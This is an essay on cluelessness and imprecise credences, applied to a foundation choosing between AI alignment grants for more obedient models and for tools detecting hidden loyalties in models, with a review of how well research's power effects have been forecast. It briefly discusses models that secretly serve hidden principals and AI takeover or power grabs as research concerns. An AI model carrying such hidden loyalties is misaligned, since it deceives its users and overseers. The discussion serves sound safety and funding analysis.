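A person with precise credences assigns a single probability to each proposition. Greaves and Mogensen both explore the idea that weak or conflicting evidence calls for imprecise credences instead. These are sets of probability functions, each a complete and consistent assignment of probabilities that the evidence allows. Each function gives every grant an expected total. In the illustrative figures, A's totals run from −0.12 to +0.28 units and B's from +0.06 to +0.26. The rule "choose the highest expected value" then no longer determines which grant to choose, because each grant has many expected values.

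Mogensen defends a replacement called maximality, which permits an option unless some alternative is better under every probability function one accepts. This rule is attractive because it yields no preference where the functions disagree. If the totals of the two grants vary independently, A's total minus B's ranges from −0.38 to +0.22. A is better under some functions and B under others, so the foundation may fund either.

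The picture changes if the same conditions push both grants up or down together. Let s run from 0, where both grants do as badly as they can, to 1, where both do as well as they can:

A = −0.12 + 0.40s

B = 0.06 + 0.20s

A − B = −0.18 + 0.20s

A is ahead only when s is above 0.9. Maximality still permits A, though on a much thinner basis.

Two options are incomparable when neither is better and they are not equally good. Suppose B's applicants find a way to add 0.03 units of benefit. If A and B had been equally good, B would now be the better grant. If their totals are independent, however, the gap now runs from −0.41 to +0.19, and the foundation still cannot rank them. If the totals move together, the gap runs from −0.21 to −0.01, and B is better under every function. Finding out what drives both grants' results could therefore help the foundation more than small improvements to either.

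A precise reasoner who takes the midpoint of each range gets 0.08 for A and 0.16 for B, and picks B. Other rules give other verdicts on the same illustrative figures:

| Rule | What the foundation may do |
|---|---|
| Go by the midpoints | Fund B |
| Maximality | Fund A or B, but not decline both |
| Go by the worst expected total | Fund B (+0.06 against −0.12) |
| Accept an option only if no alternative is better under any function | Nothing, not even decline both |
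| Leave power effects out | Fund A (0.20 against 0.10) |

Maximality forbids declining both because B does better than nothing under every function. If only A had applied, funding A and funding nothing would both be permissible. Once B applies, funding nothing becomes impermissible but funding A does not, and Mogensen acknowledges that the rule works this way. He rejects a requirement to rank options by their worst expected total, since rationality surely does not demand such pessimism. Greaves considers the rule that permits none of the options, and finds that neither it nor maximality explains why cluelessness is so uncomfortable. If maximality fully captured the foundation's situation, its choice would be like that of Buridan's ass, the donkey that starved between two equally good piles of hay, and few people find that choice troubling. She tentatively prefers a third view, on which it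 is indeterminate whether funding A is permissible.

Mogensen admits that maximality has serious faults. One appears when choices come in sequence, as in a problem devised by the philosopher Adam Elga. In a version with grants and illustrative numbers, one grant gains 15 units if companies are the greater danger and loses 10 if governments are, and a second grant does the reverse. Funding both gains 5 units in either case. But if the foundation's probability that companies are the greater danger ranges from below 40% to above 60%, maximality allows it to reject each grant when it considers that grant alone, and so miss the certain gain. A foundation can avoid this by judging its grants as a portfolio.

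In an essay that shared second prize in a competition on cluelessness (Aldred and Tremlett 2026, *Results*), Magnus Vinding complains that maximality is too sensitive to outliers, since one function that ranks the options differently is enough to turn a clear preference into none. He proposes degrees of preference, measured, for example, by dividing the difference between two options' midpoints by the sum of their half-widths. This measure is 0 when the midpoints coincide and 1 when the ranges just touch. For the two grants it is 0.08 / (0.20 + 0.10), or about 0.27 in favour of B. The competition's judges found the idea interesting, but one of them, Jesse Clifton, doubted that anyone knows the edges of their own ranges well enough to use it. The worry is fair, since even the ranges in the example are invented.

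### The critics' argument in premises

With these notions in hand, one can state the critics' argument more exactly:

1. An effect should count in a choice only if one can say which option it favours.
2. The power effects of research pass through many steps, and some of those steps can reverse them.
3. Our credences about those steps are too imprecise to settle the direction of the whole.

Therefore funders should leave power effects out when they choose research.

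#### Leaving an effect out gives it a value

A foundation that leaves out power effects compares the grants on safety alone. Grant A then scores 0.20 and grant B 0.10, so A wins, whereas B wins if power effects are counted at their midpoints. Leaving them out gives the same result as assuming that both are exactly zero. In the illustrative figures, A's power effect ranges from −0.32 to +0.08 units, so zero is close to its most favourable value. B's ranges from −0.04 to +0.16, so zero is close to its least favourable value. A critic who leaves power effects out because the midpoints are arbitrary is therefore still using a precise number, zero, which favours A.

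Only simple cluelessness would justify counting the effects on power as zero. It requires the reasons on each side to mirror each other, but the reasons to think obedient models strengthen companies do not mirror the reasons to think these models help regulators.

An effect of unknown direction can also matter by undoing a comparison that would otherwise be clear. On safety alone, A is better than B under every function. Once the foundation includes the power effects, the grants become incomparable, and it can no longer honestly report that A is better. Mogensen makes the same kind of argument about charities. A charity that grants wishes to critically ill children spends about $7,500 on each wish, while GiveWell, a charity evaluator, estimated in 2018 that the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bednets, could save a young child's life for about $4,500. On the foreseeable effects,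 the bednets are clearly better. Mogensen also counts the effects on population, even though they are hard to weigh, and concludes that a donor who cares only about the impartial good need not prefer the bednets. Critics who cite this literature to support ignoring power effects draw nearly the opposite lesson from it.

They could instead propose bracketing, which means setting aside the effects one is clueless about and deciding by the rest, without claiming that the effects set aside are zero. Bracketing is a different rule and needs its own defence.

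#### How much the number of steps matters

Suppose an effect starts out good, and each of n steps independently preserves its direction with probability p and reverses it otherwise. The expected effect is then the original multiplied by

(2p − 1)ⁿ

With five steps and p at 90%, the expected effect is about 33% of the original, and the effect points the right way 66% of the time. With ten steps, these figures fall to about 11% and 55%. A long chain therefore makes the expected effect small but doesn't change its sign, as long as p is above one half at every step.

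The sign of the effect is unclear if p could be above or below one half at any step. If p could be anything from 40% to 90%, for example, that step multiplies the effect by something between −0.2 and +0.8. One such step is enough, even in a short chain, so critics would do better to name the doubtful step than to count steps. For grant B, a good candidate is what companies would do with hidden control of their models. Other steps can fail without reversing the effect. If B's researchers find no working test, the grant has wasted money, but it probably hasn't given anyone power.

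#### The safety benefit runs along the same chain

Grant A makes AI takeover less likely only if researchers find a method, companies use it, and it keeps working in more capable systems. Companies must also not respond by releasing systems sooner or testing them less. Guest and colleagues worried about such reversals, in which research creates false security or partly succeeds and makes a risky product profitable. The illustrative figures treat A's effect on takeover as known. But if it could be anything from a fall of 0.30 points to a rise of 0.05, its sign is unknown, and by the critics' own standard the foundation must leave it out too. That would leave cost and competence, but neither is a reason to fund research unless the research does some good.

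The argument therefore counts against every ranking of alignment research by its effects, including the rankings its proponents want to keep. They can reply that power effects depend on further steps, since rivals, officials and courts all react once a technique is in use. Power effects are probably harder to predict than safety benefits for this reason. But the difference is one of degree, and nobody has shown that it justifies leaving power effects out while counting safety benefits.

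#### How imprecise our credences are

Mogensen concedes that he cannot prove that rational credences must be spread widely enough to make his charities incomparable. Philosophers have no accepted rule for how wide a spread the evidence calls for. One proposal is that a credence should cover every chance that the evidence leaves open. Mogensen cites a counterexample from the philosopher James Joyce. A coin with a black side and a grey side comes from an urn in which every coin biased towards black has a partner equally biased towards grey. The chance of grey could be almost anything, yet one's credence in grey should be exactly one half. Mogensen says that his own argument rests largely on an intuition, which he considers forceful and widely shared, and the claim that power effects are too uncertain to sign has no firmer basis.

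Some comparisons are possible even when the ranges are wide. Greaves points out that we can know which of two acts has the higher expected value without estimating either value. Suppose grant B comes in two versions, one that gives the auditing tools only to the executive and one that also gives them to courts and legislators. Both versions might teach people to hide loyalties better, so they share a large unknown effect that could be anywhere between −1 and +1 unit. If wider access adds 0.05 units whatever the shared effect turns out to be, the second version is better under every function, even though nobody knows whether either version does good. Comparisons between versions of one grant will have this structure more often than comparisons between A and B.

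Much of the imprecision in the philosophical cases comes from effects in the distant future. Mogensen cites Nick Bostrom's calculation that cutting the risk of human extinction by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. At these stakes, a guess about a tiny change in extinction risk outweighs everything known about malaria. Whether grant B will make a power grab more likely in the next ten years is a much smaller question, and the people who answer it may live to find out whether they were right.

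A foundation that considers only effects in the next decade needs a reason for doing so. It has a reason to care about the decade for its own sake if it thinks that people alive now are entitled to check those who rule them. But if it fears a power grab mainly because the winners might shape all later history, it has to consider the distant future too.

### DiGiovanni's argument from unawareness

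Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, set out a more radical argument in a sequence of posts in 2025 and restated it in June 2026. In *Cluelessness*, a post with the same title as Greaves's paper, DiGiovanni (2026) bases the argument on unawareness. People have not thought of some of the possible outcomes of their actions, and they understand others too coarsely to evaluate them. For example, "humans keep control of AI" covers futures from wonderful to dreadful.

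He asks what could justify preferring one action to another on impartial altruistic grounds, which means giving weight to everyone the action might affect, however distant. His argument has three premises. The normative premise is that one needs grounds to expect that an idealised version of oneself, able to add up all the possible consequences, would give the preferred action the higher expected value. Seeming good by some rule of thumb isn't enough. The conceptual premise is that someone whose understanding is coarse enough has no such grounds, and can't get them from a precise estimate or an informal best guess. The empirical premise is that our understanding of any two actions is that coarse. It follows that nobody has an impartial altruistic justification for preferring any action to any other.

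DiGiovanni supports the empirical premise partly with history. People trying to improve the world at large have repeatedly discovered considerations that made an apparently good project look bad, so they have probably missed others. Bostrom's early support for superintelligence is an example from this field. The possibilities that occur to people are also a biased sample, since people notice what interests them.

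This makes the critics' doubts about the causal chain harder to answer. A foundation that had checked every step it could name would still have to worry about steps it had not imagined. But the conclusion applies far beyond power effects. When a reader asked how often people are clueless, DiGiovanni answered that, from an impartial point of view, people are probably now clueless about every pair of actions, which would include the choice between two safety grants with no power effects.

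He also says that people who accept his normative standard, but reject his premise that best guesses can't meet it, should take into account as many considerations as they can, even far-fetched ones. So a critic who rejects his argument because they trust best guesses has to make a best guess about power effects too.

#### Best guesses

Several replies defend best guesses. Gregory Lewis argues that people's guesses about hard geopolitical questions do better than chance, and that guessing which actions are better uses similar abilities. DiGiovanni answers that there is no direct evidence that intuitions about the total consequences of actions track the truth. Success at short-range forecasting is weak evidence that they do, known biases are evidence that they may not, and it is unclear how to weigh the two. This answer is strong for questions about the whole future but much weaker for a forecast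 of who will be using a new auditing tool in five years, because people can check such forecasts and learn from them.

Lewis and Carl Shulman also hold that precise numbers lead to better decisions in practice. DiGiovanni objects that this is circular, because one needs precise probabilities to say which decisions were better on average. The objection seems right for decisions whose results nobody will ever see, but less so for forecasts that one can score against events.

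The philosopher William MacAskill has suggested that unforeseen harms and benefits cancel out, as they do for the old lady. DiGiovanni replies that not knowing the direction of the unknown effects is no reason to think they balance exactly. Finding a new consideration should also change one's view of those still undiscovered, which breaks the symmetry. Robi Rahman, commenting on the post, saw this as good news, because if discoveries carry information about what remains hidden, people should update on it and act. DiGiovanni answered that the information points in several directions and that the overall update is unclear.

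Ben West (2026), in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, treats the problem as one of unfinished calculation. When a new argument changes his mind, he often already had all the relevant facts but had not combined them. On this view, the foundation's estimate is the result of a partial calculation, with a definite value that may change with more work. That makes best guesses less mysterious, but it does not show how far the present estimate is from the final one.

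Richard Ngo objects that people are unaware of many things in ordinary life too, and nobody thinks them clueless there. DiGiovanni says cluelessness begins when a comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. He thinks people avoid it when they understand the mechanisms well and have a record of success in similar cases. A funder can use this test without accepting his conclusion. People understand fairly well how a company gains access to a model, but they don't understand how a government would behave with an army of obedient AI systems, and nobody has a record of predicting it.

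#### The demand for an idealised comparison

Another group of replies rejects the standard that DiGiovanni sets. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell and Mogensen think some actions are so obviously better than others that we should doubt a clever premise before we doubt the comparison. In 2019 Mogensen was already inclined to believe the usual conclusions about which causes do the most good, although he could not find a decision theory that supported them. DiGiovanni responds that nobody can just see that one action has better total consequences, because judging this means weighing the consequences, and the judgment is no more secure than one's beliefs about them. Whether or not this response succeeds when the choice is between saving a child and doing nothing, it works well against confident intuitions about research grants, since nobody can tell at a glance that one grant is better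 than another.

Elliott Thornley's essay, which won the competition, accepts imprecise credences and argues that they still justify some preferences. It starts from a fault in maximality that Mogensen had also noted, namely that the rule can permit an option that isn't best under any probability function. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that a third application, grant C, is worth 0.10 units under a function that is most favorable to A and least favorable to B, and 0.05 units under the opposite function.

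| Expected total (units) | A at its best, B at its worst | A at its worst, B at its best |
|---|---|---|
| Grant A | +0.28 | −0.12 |
| Grant B | +0.06 | +0.26 |
| Grant C | +0.10 | +0.05 |
| Coin toss between A and B | +0.17 | +0.07 |

Neither A nor B beats C in both columns, but the coin toss does. If these are the only two functions the foundation accepts, it has a reason to prefer the toss to C, even though it has no reason to prefer A to B. Thornley concludes that people can sometimes rule out options that aren't best under any function they accept and choose one that is best under at least one. According to Aldred and Tremlett, Clifton called this a neat argument but thought that being best under one function was very weak support, because the same option might look terrible under another. Grant A, for example, is far ahead in one column and does harm in the other.

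#### Consistency and deference

Some philosophers argue that incomparability leads to inconsistent choices. Johan Gustafsson's version is a money pump, a series of trades, each of them permissible, that leaves a person worse off than at the start. DiGiovanni points out that the argument assumes people must ignore their past choices when deciding what to do next. He finds this assumption much less plausible than his own premises. A foundation can avoid this kind of loss by taking its past grants into account when it makes new ones.

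Other objections appeal to deference principles, which say roughly that people should prefer what they know their better-informed selves would prefer. The philosopher Caspar Hare published a puzzle about this in 2010. In a version with grants, a coin toss decides which of two sealed envelopes holds grant A and which holds grant B, and the left envelope also gets a bonus of 0.01 units. While both are sealed, the left one is better under every probability function, since each is equally likely to hold either grant. But the foundation knows that its preference for the left one will vanish when it opens them, whichever grant is there, because 0.01 units is too little to settle the choice between A and B.

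DiGiovanni replies that deference principles do not bear on which option has the better expected consequences, so they cannot justify preferring A or B. This seems correct, but it doesn't solve the puzzle, because anyone who accepts incomparability still has to give up either a natural preference for the bonus or a natural form of respect for better information.

The argument remains contested. In August 2026, the EA Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as possible, held an essay competition as part of its *Cluelessness Critiques Week*. It drew 76 essays, and Aldred and Tremlett report that the judges had not significantly changed their minds. The judges were DiGiovanni himself, Mogensen and Clifton, so this is weak evidence that the critics failed. *Announcing cluelessness critiques competition* says the essays could in principle influence the priorities of Macroscopic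 Ventures, the funder where Clifton directs grants, though the bar is high.

### Paralysis

Maximality's problem is that it permits several options and forbids few. This is the opposite of the problem critics often raise, that a foundation that worries about power effects will never decide. In the illustrative case, maximality permits funding A or B and forbids only declining both. If B's worst total were below zero, declining both would also be permissible, but it would still be no better than funding B. Cluelessness is therefore no reason to stop, but the foundation can no longer say that the balance of consequences required its choice.

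A foundation that keeps funding the same work is also making a choice that affects who holds power. If its portfolio is mostly work that makes models more obedient, renewing it strengthens whoever directs those models, by as much as grant A would. The critics' doubts about the direction of power effects apply equally to renewing the portfolio and to changing it.

Nate Soares and others argue against incomparability on the grounds that anyone who has to act has to compare the options. DiGiovanni answers that being forced to choose gives no reason to choose any particular option. He is right, but the point about forced choice is still a good reply to paralysis, because the foundation's board will do something on the day of its meeting whether or not it can rank the grants.

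Greaves observes that complex cluelessness is everywhere, from a government's decision to go to war or raise taxes to a person's choice of degree or decision to give up caffeine. Most people settle such questions somewhat arbitrarily and are not much bothered by it. She suggests that being unable to act whenever the arguments are inconclusive would be close to an illness. She leaves open whether donors paralysed by doubts about distant effects are also making a mistake, or whether their unease has some other source. By her account, this unease leads some people who would otherwise give generously to give little or nothing.

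Cluelessness about total consequences also doesn't mean that nothing matters. DiGiovanni stresses that his argument doesn't undermine other values, such as honesty and compassion. A foundation could fund grant B because it thinks selling the public a model that secretly serves someone else is wrong, whatever the total consequences. But a comment on *Announcing cluelessness critiques competition* reports one judge's observation that any plausible morality has to give some weight to consequences, for instance by telling people to save two drowning children rather than one. Defenders of such a morality then have to explain how to weigh those consequences without running into cluelessness again. The foundation would face the same problem if it had two applications for work against secret loyalties and could fund only one.

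Maximality carries a different danger because it is so permissive. If it allows a board to fund either grant, the board can fund the one it preferred before the discussion began, and the rule provides no grounds for objecting.

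## How well the power effects of research have been predicted

The right width for the foundation's ranges depends partly on how accurate such forecasts have been in the past. A forecast of a grant's power effect combines three predictions: whether the field will advance, who will use the results, and how their use will change the balance of power. People can predict the progress of established technologies fairly well. There is much less evidence about how well they make the other two predictions. Most of it comes from researchers looking back at what happened, and hardly any from scoring forecasts made in advance.

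### Whether a field will advance

Some of the best evidence concerns the costs of technologies. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, from transistors to beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. From every past date the data allowed, they forecast costs up to 20 years ahead by assuming that the average change over the previous five years would continue. They then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with the actual costs.

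In their model, the cost of a technology changes each year by a steady percentage plus a random shock, and the shocks add up. If the forecaster estimates the trend from m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the expected squared error grows in proportion to

τ + τ² / m

The first term comes from the accumulated shocks and the second from misjudging the trend, an error that grows with every year the trend is extended. With m = 5, the expression equals 1.2 for one year and 30 for ten, so the typical error is five times as large at ten years as at one. Actual squared errors grew in much this way but were about twice as large, because a year of unusually fast or slow progress tends to be followed by another. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, the model matched the errors well. They could therefore give probabilities as well as a best guess, such as a chance of about 5% that solar panels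 would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

Experts have sometimes done much worse than this simple method. Farmer and Lafond report that for several decades, forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three. They suggest using trends alongside expert opinion, since experts may have the same information, follow one another or have something to gain.

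Their results somewhat overstate how well a forecaster could have done at the time. They dropped 13 technologies, including nuclear power, because the full record showed no significant fall in cost, and a forecaster could not have known in advance which technologies those would be. The method also requires past cost data. A foundation could use it to forecast the price of the computing power that auditors need, but not the cost of a test for hidden loyalties that nobody has invented yet.

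Researchers have also begun to forecast the direction of research. *A research world model of power engineering learns its dynamics and reveals what-ifs* (Sui, Zhang and Lin, 2026) is about the engineering of electricity supply, not political power. The researchers used a language model to extract the problems, methods and objects from the abstracts of 1.14 million papers. They then trained neural networks on how the links between these concepts had developed, and tested the networks on held-out data from later years.

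In one test, set in December 2019, the model ranked about 2.05 million pairs of a method and a problem or object that no paper had yet linked. Within two years, papers had linked 72% of the 100 pairs it ranked highest, compared with 1.75% of all the pairs. A standard rule based on shared neighbours in the network scored 23%. For pairs that no earlier paper had mentioned together, the model's score fell to 50%, against a base rate of about 1%. The model did less well with the new terms that came with the recent growth of AI, which matters for a funder of AI research. It correctly ranked these terms as the fastest growing but underestimated how large they would become, and three corrections planned in advance did not help.

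A funder also needs to predict what a grant will change, which is harder than predicting where a field is heading. Sui and colleagues studied sudden bursts of papers that combined a method and a target for the first time. They compared later interest in those concepts with interest in five similar concepts that had seen no burst. For the methods involved, the model got the direction of the effect right 87% of the time in the third of cases with the largest predicted effects, but only 55% of the time in the third with the smallest, barely better than chance. One grant usually makes a small difference to a field, so the lower figure is probably closer to the accuracy the foundation could expect.

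Even with more than a million papers, Sui and colleagues could not separate the effect of funding from what would have happened anyway. Topics seemed to grow after a new funder arrived, but a placebo comparison showed just as much growth, which suggests that funders move into topics that are already growing. The same problem applies to grant A, the application for more obedient models. If companies would have developed its method at about the same time without the grant, the grant has little effect on power, however much the method strengthens them.

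### Who will use the results

Computer vision is the branch of AI that interprets images and video, and the uses of its research are unusually well documented. In *The Surveillance AI Pipeline*, Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues (2023) studied more than 19,000 papers from the field's leading conference between 1990 and 2020, and more than 23,000 patents that cited them. They classed a patent as a surveillance patent if it contained at least one word from a list of indicators. *Nature* published the study in 2025.

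Surveillance patents cited 50% of the papers from the 1990s that had been cited in any patent, and 79% of those from the 2010s. The number of papers cited in surveillance patents rose more than fivefold between the two decades. Most of that rise came from the growth of the field. The number of papers cited in any patent grew 3.5-fold, from 664 to 2,327, while the share cited in surveillance patents grew about 1.6-fold.

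Kalluri and colleagues found that the pattern was widespread. At 74% of institutions with at least ten patented papers, surveillance patents had used most of those papers, and the same was true of 69% of subfields. Trinity College Dublin, where one of the researchers works, lists Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon University and MIT as the institutions that produced the most such research, and the United States, China and Britain as the leading countries. A vision researcher in 2000 could have made a reasonable guess from the field's record about how likely a patented paper was to be used in surveillance patents, without knowing anything about future politics. The guess would have been too low, because the share of patented papers used this way kept rising.

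Many papers also revealed their uses. Kalluri and colleagues read 100 papers and 100 patents closely and found that 90% of these documents described extracting data about people. Some described people as "objects", which made the use harder to spot. One paper's stated aim was only to improve object classification, and its text never mentioned people, but tiny labels in its first figure included "person" and "person sitting". A funder who looked at researchers' test images would have made a better forecast than one who read only the abstract.

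The 79% covers only papers that patents cite, so it is not the chance that a given vision paper will lead to surveillance. A patent may also cite a paper without depending on it, and many patented inventions never reach the market. The figure also depends on how surveillance is defined. Kalluri and colleagues define it broadly enough to cover gathering or paying attention to any data connected to other people. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses a narrower definition in its study of visual surveillance research, which covers algorithms that someone could use to watch individuals or groups, such as facial recognition. CSET notes that these algorithms often serve harmless commercial purposes, such as tagging friends in photos.

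The largest gap in the patent evidence for questions about power is that a patent does not show who will eventually use the technology. A shop counting its customers and a police force following a dissident may use much the same software, with very different effects on power. The patents support a prediction that somebody will use vision research to watch people, but they are much weaker evidence of who will.

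Purchase records provide better evidence on this. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) matched almost 3 million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with a list of 7,837 firms that produced facial-recognition AI, and found 28,023 contracts between these firms and public security agencies. In one, from 2018, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people. The police were clearly major users, but only 14% of the firms had any such contract, so most firms must have relied on other customers.

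### What happened to the balance of power

Beraja and colleagues also asked whether the technology strengthened the state against its citizens. They combined the contracts with records of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of its usual variation), local police forces' purchases of facial-recognition AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. The police also bought more cameras. Forces that bought the AI went on to hire fewer officers, and more of those they hired worked at desks.

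It was harder to establish whether the purchases reduced unrest. Places that expect trouble buy more AI, so a simple comparison might suggest that AI causes protests. Beraja and colleagues got around this problem by using the weather, because conditions such as thunder and rain affect whether people protest on a given day, whatever their grievances. They used 18 weather measurements, and whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day, to estimate how much unrest to expect in each place. They then checked whether weather that favoured unrest led to less of it where the police already had more AI.

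An increase of one standard deviation in police AI weakened the effect of such weather by about a quarter, and AI combined with cameras weakened it by about half. Cameras alone made no clear difference. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies outside the security services also made no clear difference, which suggests that the result does not merely reflect better-run or more modern local governments. But the estimate for police AI alone is imprecise. Its standard error in the basic version of the analysis is about half its size, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate.

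Governments that bought AI to control protest also helped to finance the next round of development. Within two years of a first security contract signed after local unrest, firms produced about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of nearly half, and some of the new software was for commercial customers. The firms also became about three times as likely to start exporting. A forecast based only on the AI's first use would have missed these effects.

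This is good evidence that a technology shifted power between local authorities and potential protesters. It is not evidence about China's political system as a whole, and Beraja and colleagues do not claim that the country's stability depends mainly on AI. The study also starts from the purchase of the technology, so it cannot show what difference any particular piece of research made or whether anyone at the time predicted the effect.

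Predictions about the internet have a more mixed record. In his 2010 essay *Liberation Technology*, the political scientist Larry Diamond argued that the internet and mobile phones helped citizens express opinions and organise protests. He also warned that autocrats were learning to master the same tools, and thought the outcome would depend on political organisation and strategy. In their 2015 study *Empowering Activists or Autocrats?*, Espen Geelmuyden Rød and Nils Weidmann found that authoritarian regimes intent on preventing independent public debate were more likely to expand the internet, and found no sign that its spread moved authoritarian states towards democracy. Yet Beraja and colleagues cite several later studies in which social media helped protest movements and populist parties in a wide range of countries.

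Diamond's caution has held up better than the simple hope that the internet would free people. But he did not predict which side would win in which country, and a funder deciding whether to support internet research in 2010 would have wanted to know that.

Facial recognition may have had a clearer effect than the internet because fewer people had the means to use it. Identifying people in a crowd requires cameras in public places and a large collection of faces linked to names, which the Chinese police had and protesters did not. Anyone with a phone could use the internet, so what each side gained depended on how the other responded. Two cases chosen after the event prove little, since it is easy to find a story that fits whatever happened. But a funder can examine in advance who would be able to use a technology.

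### Effects that follow from who has access

The design of a cryptographic system can partly determine who gains power from it. The cryptographer Phillip Rogaway argued in *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work* (2015) that cryptography rearranges power and that some designs inherently favour a particular party. One of his examples was identity-based encryption. In ordinary public-key encryption, each person creates two keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret. Identity-based encryption lets people send someone a secure message knowing only that person's email address. But a central authority has to produce everyone's secret keys from a master key, and whoever holds the master key can read everyone's messages.

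Anyone who understands the mathematics can predict that the holder of the master key will be able to read messages, whatever the political situation, but not what the holder will do with that ability. A hospital that runs the system for its own staff and a ministry that runs it for a whole country would have the same technical power, with very different consequences. Designers can also change the result by dividing the master key among several bodies, so that none can read messages alone.

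*Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term* (Friederich 2025) distinguishes insensitive causes, which would still produce their effects in a wide range of circumstances, from sensitive ones, which small changes would disrupt. The link between pressing a switch and lighting a lamp is insensitive, because it holds whatever the weather or the mood of the people in the room. The link between helping Greaves's old lady and the birth of a particular child is extremely sensitive. There is no sharp line between the two kinds, and even the lamp depends on the electricity supply.

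Friederich argues that sensitive effects usually involve only simple cluelessness, so people can set them aside. Insensitive effects deserve more attention, and people can study them because they recur. GiveWell, for example, considered whether bednets made mosquitoes resistant to insecticide, damaged local markets for nets, caused unequal treatment within communities or drew skilled workers away from more urgent tasks. It concluded that none of these effects was likely to outweigh the benefits.

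When only one group can use a technique, its effect on that group often depends little on political circumstances. For example, a better method for filtering training data will help the companies that train frontier models under almost any government, because only they control the training. Political reactions are less uniform. Some depend on accidents, such as which minister is in office when an auditing tool arrives, and a foundation can ignore these. Others are regular enough to study, such as how often governments let courts inspect government systems. The worst case for a forecaster is a reaction that would probably follow a pattern but has no precedent, such as how a government would use an obedient AI army.

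Facts about access can narrow the foundation's ranges. In the illustrative figures, grant A's best case was a fall of 0.10 points in the chance of a power grab, assuming that regulators would run dependable AI systems of their own. Suppose the foundation finds that no regulator has or plans to get such systems, and changes this figure to zero. Grant B, which funds tools for detecting hidden loyalties, had a worst case of a 0.25-point rise in the chance of a power grab by a government. Suppose the grant's terms ensure that courts and independent auditors get the tools too, and that this reduces the worst-case rise to 0.15 points. The other figures stay the same.

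| Revised illustrative figures | Grant A | Grant B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the chance of a power grab (percentage points) | 0 to +0.40 | −0.20 to −0.05 |
| Total effect (units) | +0.20 to −0.12 | +0.26 to +0.14 |

Grant B now makes a power grab less likely across its whole range. The sign of A's total is still unknown, but A could now beat B by at most 0.06 units, down from 0.22, while B could still beat A by up to 0.38. Finding out who runs AI systems and who will receive a tool takes some work but little foresight. The reduction to 0.15 points, however, is still a guess about how officials would behave once courts could check them.

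If cost is all that keeps outsiders from using a technique, a foundation can use cost trends to estimate roughly when they will be able to afford it. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the cost of solar modules halved about every seven years and that of transistors in less than a year and a half. Cost trends don't help predict when a company will lift barriers it maintains on purpose, such as keeping its model's weights secret.

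Friederich warns that several insensitive effects can still combine in ways that are hard to predict. Research on reflecting sunlight to cool the planet might give governments a workable technique, but it might also make them less determined to cut emissions, and so increase warming overall. Both effects could occur under a wide range of conditions, yet nobody might be able to say which was stronger. GiveWell could look at the past record of bednet programmes, but geoengineering has no such record, and even a small trial might weaken efforts to cut emissions. Friederich thinks this is the usual situation in attempts to reduce threats to humanity's survival, and that projects with no plausible way to backfire are surprisingly hard to find.

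Grant A would pose the same difficulty if regulators had AI systems of their own, because the foundation would have to judge whether the regulators or the companies gained more. A funder can use access to identify who can use a technique, but only to estimate roughly how much each of them will gain, and the net effect on power depends on those gains.

### What researchers foresee when they have to write it down

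In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, required researchers to add a statement about the broader impact of their work, including possible harms. These statements could have started a record of predictions. Nanayakkara, Diakopoulos and Hullman (2020), in *Anticipatory Ethics and the Role of Uncertainty*, examined why such statements are difficult to write. They feared that researchers would dismiss the task as guesswork, and argued that some of the uncertainty can be reduced.

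They compare writing a statement to building a small model of society. Researchers choose which factors to include, estimate how each one behaves, and use the model to imagine what could happen. Their example is deepfakes (realistic fake recordings of real people) in an election. Researchers may be wrong about how quickly false stories spread on social media, but they can correct this by reading the evidence or asking people who have run for office. Researchers may also leave out social media, and then careful work on the other factors won't show what happens there. Even with the right factors and good estimates, whether a particular deepfake goes viral depends partly on chance, which no research can remove in advance.

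Mistakes about grant B could arise in the same ways. The foundation can find out which agencies are likely to use its auditing tools. It might overlook that companies may act as a check on governments, and so never ask whether audits weaken that check. A scandal that happens to break in the week of a parliamentary vote could decide whether the tools become compulsory.

Nanayakkara and colleagues also suspect that researchers emphasise positive effects, because they have an incentive to present their discoveries as useful. They ask whether specialists who understand both the technology and society should predict these effects instead, or at least help. They would also like researchers to disclose how they reached their conclusions, so readers can see which factors they considered.

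These statements can't be used to measure how well researchers predict. Nanayakkara and colleagues deliberately focus on what could happen and leave out probabilities. A statement that a method "could be misused for surveillance" has no date or probability, and remains true whether or not anyone misuses the method. In a 2021 study, the same three researchers read 300 of the NeurIPS statements and sorted the consequences they described. The results show what the researchers who wrote the statements thought worth mentioning, but not whether they were right. The short impact forecasts that the Future of Life Institute asks for have the same limitation, unless applicants make predictions that others can check later.

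AI systems are not yet much good at choosing between research proposals, though they might in time help funders do so. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose between the proposals in 92 pairs, all for AI safety research, and compared the answers with experts' labels. The best model matched the experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. Guessing would score 50% on average, with a standard error of about five points for 92 pairs, so the best model was only modestly better than chance. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with newer models, they scored near chance or below it. *TASTE* measures agreement about the quality of proposals, not foresight about power. Experts could agree that a proposal was excellent without knowing whom the research would strengthen.

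## Finding a justification after the choice is made

Critics of distributional reasoning also suspect that funders pick the research they like and work out its power effects afterwards, which psychologists and philosophers call post-hoc rationalization. When forecasts are this uncertain, a board that already prefers grant B, which funds tools for detecting hidden loyalties, can probably find a plausible argument for it.

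Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016), in *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, describe how people rationalize. A person favours a conclusion because of something that is poor evidence for it, such as self-interest. That factor then biases the person's search for reasons, and the person sincerely offers reasons that don't mention it. In one example, Dana buys a newspaper and gets a $20 bill in her change instead of a $1 bill. She keeps it, telling herself that the seller is a fool, that he has sold her wet newspapers and that everyone keeps extra change. She would have condemned anyone else who did the same.

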